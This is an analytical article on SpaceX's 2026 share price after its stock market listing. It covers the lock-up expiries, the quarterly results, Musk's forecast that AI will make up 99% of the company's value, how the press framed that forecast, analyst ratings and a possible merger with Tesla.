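SpaceX's shares began trading at $150 on 12 June and reached $225.64 four days later. On 4 August they closed at $125.33, below the offering price. By then the company had lost more than $1 trillion of market value since the peak, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth*.

Scarcity had helped push the price up in June. SpaceX sold only about 5% of its shares to the public, and several stock indexes relaxed their rules to add it quickly, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, called the quick entry "a little bit of a bailout", as Roytburg (2026) reported in *A billion SpaceX shares unlock Thursday. Wall Street isn’t worried*. He meant that it gave SpaceX buyers before its insiders were free to sell.

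SpaceX's second-quarter results, published on the evening of 4 August, beat analysts' forecasts. Revenue was $7.81 billion and the loss was nine cents a share, while analysts had expected $6.93 billion and a loss of 26 cents, according to SiliconANGLE. But SpaceX also spent $18.4 billion on long-lived assets, when analysts had expected about $13 billion. The shares fell 8% that evening, which Semafor attributed largely to the spending. They closed the next day at about $108, down nearly 14%, which took about $220 billion off the company's value.

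Investors also expected insiders to sell. A *lock-up* stops employees and early investors from selling for a set time after a share offering. SpaceX's first lock-up expired on 6 August, freeing about 911 million shares, roughly 7% of the company, and more than doubling the number available to trade. Luria said traders had been selling for three or four weeks because they expected this, and would buy the shares back afterward. Roytburg (2026) concluded in *How SpaceX’s most-feared trading day turned into a 6% rally* that the slide might have had less to do with AI spending than it seemed.

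Morningstar's Nicolas Owens had expected insiders to sell most of the newly freed shares because they had held them for so long and paid so little for them. The feared sell-off did not happen. A former employee told Roytburg that "these are not people waiting to get their first dollar back," because SpaceX had bought back shares from staff about twice a year while it was private.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | What had just happened |
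|---|---|---|
| 12 June | $135 offer, $150 first trade | SpaceX went public |
| 16 June | $225.64 | Highest price of the summer |
| 4 August | $125.33 | Close before the second-quarter results |
| 5 August | about $108 | First full day after the results |
| 6 August | $114.92 | First lock-up expired |
| 7 August | $133.11 | Last close of the week before the talk |
| 21 August | about $137 | Ten days after the talk |

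The recovery supports Luria's explanation. SpaceX did not cut its spending plans between 5 and 7 August. If anything, it added to them by announcing a $16.8 billion investment in the Terafab chip plant around the time its shares rose 15.8% in a day (Ground News, *Why SpaceX Stock Just Gained 15.8%*, 2026). The spending probably set off the fall on the evening of 4 August, but fear of insider selling seems to have made it much deeper.

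Analysts and researchers already disagreed about SpaceX before the talk. JPMorgan raised its price target from $220 to $240 after the results, even as the shares fell. Cory Johnson, a strategist at Epistrophy Capital Research, said SpaceX had spare computing capacity to rent out because Grok had not impressed, and that owning a great model would be a better long-term business than renting out capacity. He complained that people analyzing Musk's companies were often just "cheerleading". Kathleen Curlee, a researcher at Georgetown University, said AI was "basically eating up" Starlink's profits and called the company "a risky bet".

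### What the shares did after 11 August

In mid-August, Benzinga's *Why Investors Are Suddenly Bullish on SpaceX Again* gave three reasons for the rebound: the lock-up had passed quietly, Musk had told staff his AI plans, and investors had more confidence in SpaceX's long-term future. By then the shares were above the $135 offer price and up 28% for the month.

The talk could have contributed only a small part of that. The shares had closed at $133.11 on the Friday before it, so they needed to rise less than 2% to pass $135. In *SpaceX Stock Drops Below IPO Price as Massive Insider Share Unlock Begins*, Raghunath (2026) lists a price of $137 for 21 August but also says the shares ended that week below $135. On either figure, they moved by no more than about 3% in two weeks.

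Another 319 million shares came out of lock-up on 20 August, and Raghunath blamed their release for that week's fall. The talk may have lifted the price by a few percent, and the new supply may then have brought it down again. Daily prices would not show whether this happened, because investors were still adjusting to the results, the first lock-up and the Terafab news when SpaceX posted the video.

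Investors also had little reason to react, since most of what Musk told staff was not new to them. He had given the figures for computing capacity on the earnings call. On 5 August, Sara Bloomberg (2026), a reporter for the news agency AFP, wrote that AI was expected to become SpaceX's leading source of revenue as early as the September quarter. Like Musk's forecast, this put AI ahead of SpaceX's other businesses, but it was weaker, because AI could be the largest segment and still bring in less than the other two combined. Three days after the talk, Patra and Kapadia reported that analysts had sharply raised their earnings estimates, which they attributed to the second-quarter results.

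### How the press framed it

Most outlets presented the talk as a list of large numbers and emphasized the one that suited their readers. Wall, writing for spaceflight readers, led with the forecast of $500 billion in revenue in 2028. Technology sites focused on the September forecast or the plan to train Grok on employees' data, and their doubts were mainly about privacy and consent. Benzinga reported a prediction few others mentioned, that within five years AI would generate 1,000 times as much internet traffic as humans.

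Benzinga also wrote that Starlink had supplied roughly 70% of revenue in the latest quarter. The correct figure was 55%, down from about 70% the quarter before. The error would have led readers to think AI was further from Musk's 99% forecast in September than it was.

Terzo used the 99% forecast to recommend Nvidia, calling it "the clearest beneficiary" for ordinary investors because Musk had committed SpaceX to Nvidia's chips. That may be good advice, but it does not depend on the forecast. Nvidia's sales to SpaceX depend on how many chips SpaceX buys, whether AI ends up as 60% or 99% of SpaceX's value.

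Chinese coverage gave the 99% figure more prominence than most American coverage did. 凤凰网 put it in the headline and listed Musk's targets without questioning any of them. It also left out his "probably" about September, which made him sound surer, and turned his forecast for 2031 into a "goal" that SpaceX could certainly reach. The technology site IT之家 was more careful. Its *马斯克：大概再过四五年，AI将占到SpaceX价值的99%* (2026) kept his looser "about four or five years" in the headline.

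Hu was the most skeptical of the three, though only mildly. The headline says Musk was "again stressing the AI narrative", and the article says SpaceX still needs reusable rockets and mass-produced satellites to put computing in orbit. That is also a useful objection to the 99% forecast, since some of the value of AI in orbit would be attributable to the rockets.

None of these articles calculated what 99% would require, and named analysts seem not to have addressed the figure. Even an analyst who believed Musk would have had nothing to enter in a model, because banks usually set share price targets for about a year ahead, while Musk was talking about 2031 and had not said how he would measure value. The valuations that analysts had published implied a much smaller share for AI, under 80% even in Morgan Stanley's most optimistic case.

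### Results in place of hype

SpaceX published its third-quarter results on 20 October, and its shares rose more than 9% the next day. Revenue was $1.6 billion above forecasts (South, 2026, *SpaceX Just Reported a 161% Jump in Quarterly Revenue*). Adjusted earnings were 45 cents a share, compared with the 13 cents analysts had expected.

*SpaceX's AI segment now drives more than half its revenue* (Rogers, 2026) quotes fund managers who thought the company had started to justify its price. Paul Kim, who runs Simplify Asset Management, said it had "gone from a pure hype story to suddenly delivering on results." Will Rhind, the head of GraniteShares, said "the story now is all about AI" and that the computing contracts were turning into revenue faster than many people had expected.

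Rhind's company sells a fund designed to rise or fall each day by twice as much as SpaceX's shares, so he benefits when people are excited about the stock. But he was right about the speed, because AI revenue beat even analysts' October forecasts.

Paul Golding, an analyst at the investment bank Macquarie, praised SpaceX's execution, its scale and its "AI compute primacy". He had used almost the same words in August, in a note quoted in InvestmentNews' *SpaceX stock tumbles as earnings reveal 'enormous price of growth'*. He already liked the company before the talk, and the third quarter did not change his opinion.

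It is also unclear how much of the 9% rise came from the results. That evening Musk also told investors that SpaceX and Tesla were looking into a merger, and Tesla's shares jumped too, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk signals Tesla and SpaceX could merge* (2026). SpaceX's results alone would not easily explain Tesla's jump. The results were good enough to lift SpaceX's shares on their own, but the merger news probably added to the rise.

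### Moffett's question about the final customer

Two days after the results, Craig Moffett of the research firm MoffettNathanson argued that the AI investment boom can last only if businesses outside the technology sector end up paying for AI. EconoTimes reported that he made the argument in an interview with the technology writer Ben Thompson.

Anthropic pays SpaceX for chips with money from its own customers and investors. If those customers are mostly software companies that are also funded by investors, SpaceX's revenue from Anthropic depends on investors' willingness to keep funding both. Banks, hospitals and manufacturers can pay for AI out of ordinary earnings, but they will only do so if it saves or makes them more than it costs.

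SpaceX's accounts cannot show which of these is happening. EconoTimes noted that the company does not say which industries its computing customers belong to or how much of its AI revenue comes from outside technology. Even if it did, those details would be of limited use without figures on Anthropic's customers, because so much of SpaceX's AI revenue comes from Anthropic.

Kim and Rhind's view of the third quarter and Moffett's view of the boom could both be right. The results showed that AI developers will pay SpaceX a great deal for computing in 2026, but Moffett was asking who will pay those developers in a few years. The research firm Gartner estimates that data center owners need $8.5 trillion through 2030, while AI will bring in at most $3.6 trillion of revenue.

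Moffett's doubt applies even more strongly to the 99% forecast. The AI market that SpaceX described to investors is far too large for technology companies to be the main buyers. AI can make up nearly all of a vastly more valuable SpaceX only if the customers Moffett is looking for appear in enormous numbers.

### Shares and ratings in December

SpaceX was worth about $1.9 trillion in early December, or roughly $140 to $150 a share if it has a little over 13 billion shares. That share price is slightly above what buyers paid in June and about a third below the peak.

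Analysts remain much more optimistic than the market. On 20 October, hours before the third-quarter results, *SpaceX (NASDAQ:SPCX) Stock Has Consensus Price Target of $221.44 According to Brokerages* (Kearing, 2026) counted 46 firms that covered the company. Of these, 29 rated the shares a buy, nine a hold, five a sell and the other three presumably a "strong buy". Their average target of $221.44 was close to the $216 that Raghunath reported in late August. In December the investment bank Jefferies kept its "buy" rating and a target of $210, according to dpa-AFX's *JEFFERIES stuft SpaceX auf 'Buy'* (2026).

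Analysts can give these ratings without agreeing with Musk's forecast. At $221 a share, SpaceX would be worth about $2.9 trillion, and an analyst who expects that valuation can recommend buying at $145 while still expecting Starlink to remain a large part of the company for decades.

Raghunath expected about 1.3 billion more insider shares to become tradable around the third-quarter results, and others when a 180-day lock-up ends, which should be about 9 December. Musk's 6.42 billion shares stay locked until June 2027. By then nearly half of SpaceX's shares will be open to trading and Musk will hold the rest, according to Axios' *SpaceX is testing market gravity* (2026). The August experience suggests that each release could lower the price temporarily, particularly beforehand, but such a drop would be weak evidence about the value of the AI business.

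### The possible merger with Tesla

People were discussing a merger of SpaceX and Tesla well before the talk. In June, The Business Times (2026), in *Elon Musk's next move may be a megamerger of SpaceX and Tesla*, cited legal experts who said some shareholders might object but could do little about it. *Why Elon Musk Wants to Merge SpaceX and Tesla* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reports that in October Musk called the merger a "good idea" and said both companies had set up committees to discuss it. He also said it was not certain, according to *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger* (Moon, 2026). The companies do not appear to have agreed on terms since then.

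*SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion* (Rao and Hoffman, 2026) reports Musk's argument that a merger would let the two companies cooperate more closely on chip design, robotics and software. They already plan to build the Terafab together, so some of this does not need a merger. *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* (Dow, 2026) objects that everyone except Musk would hold a smaller percentage of the combined company. A smaller share of a larger company can be worth just as much, so whether the other shareholders lose money depends on the price. Musk is the largest shareholder in both companies, so the other shareholders have good reason to watch how the committees set that price.

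A merger with Tesla would also make the 99% forecast harder to assess. Tesla's cars and batteries would add to the value outside AI, and AI would have to be worth 99 times that larger total. Tesla's Optimus robots could be counted either way. If Musk counted them as AI, success in robotics would help his forecast come true, though he said nothing about SpaceX owning Tesla when he made it.

Musk does not seem to have publicly repeated or withdrawn the 99% forecast since August. He has raised his targets for computing capacity and revenue, which is consistent with him still believing it. But in late October he was still counting on Starlink and the rockets to carry SpaceX through a shortage of credit.
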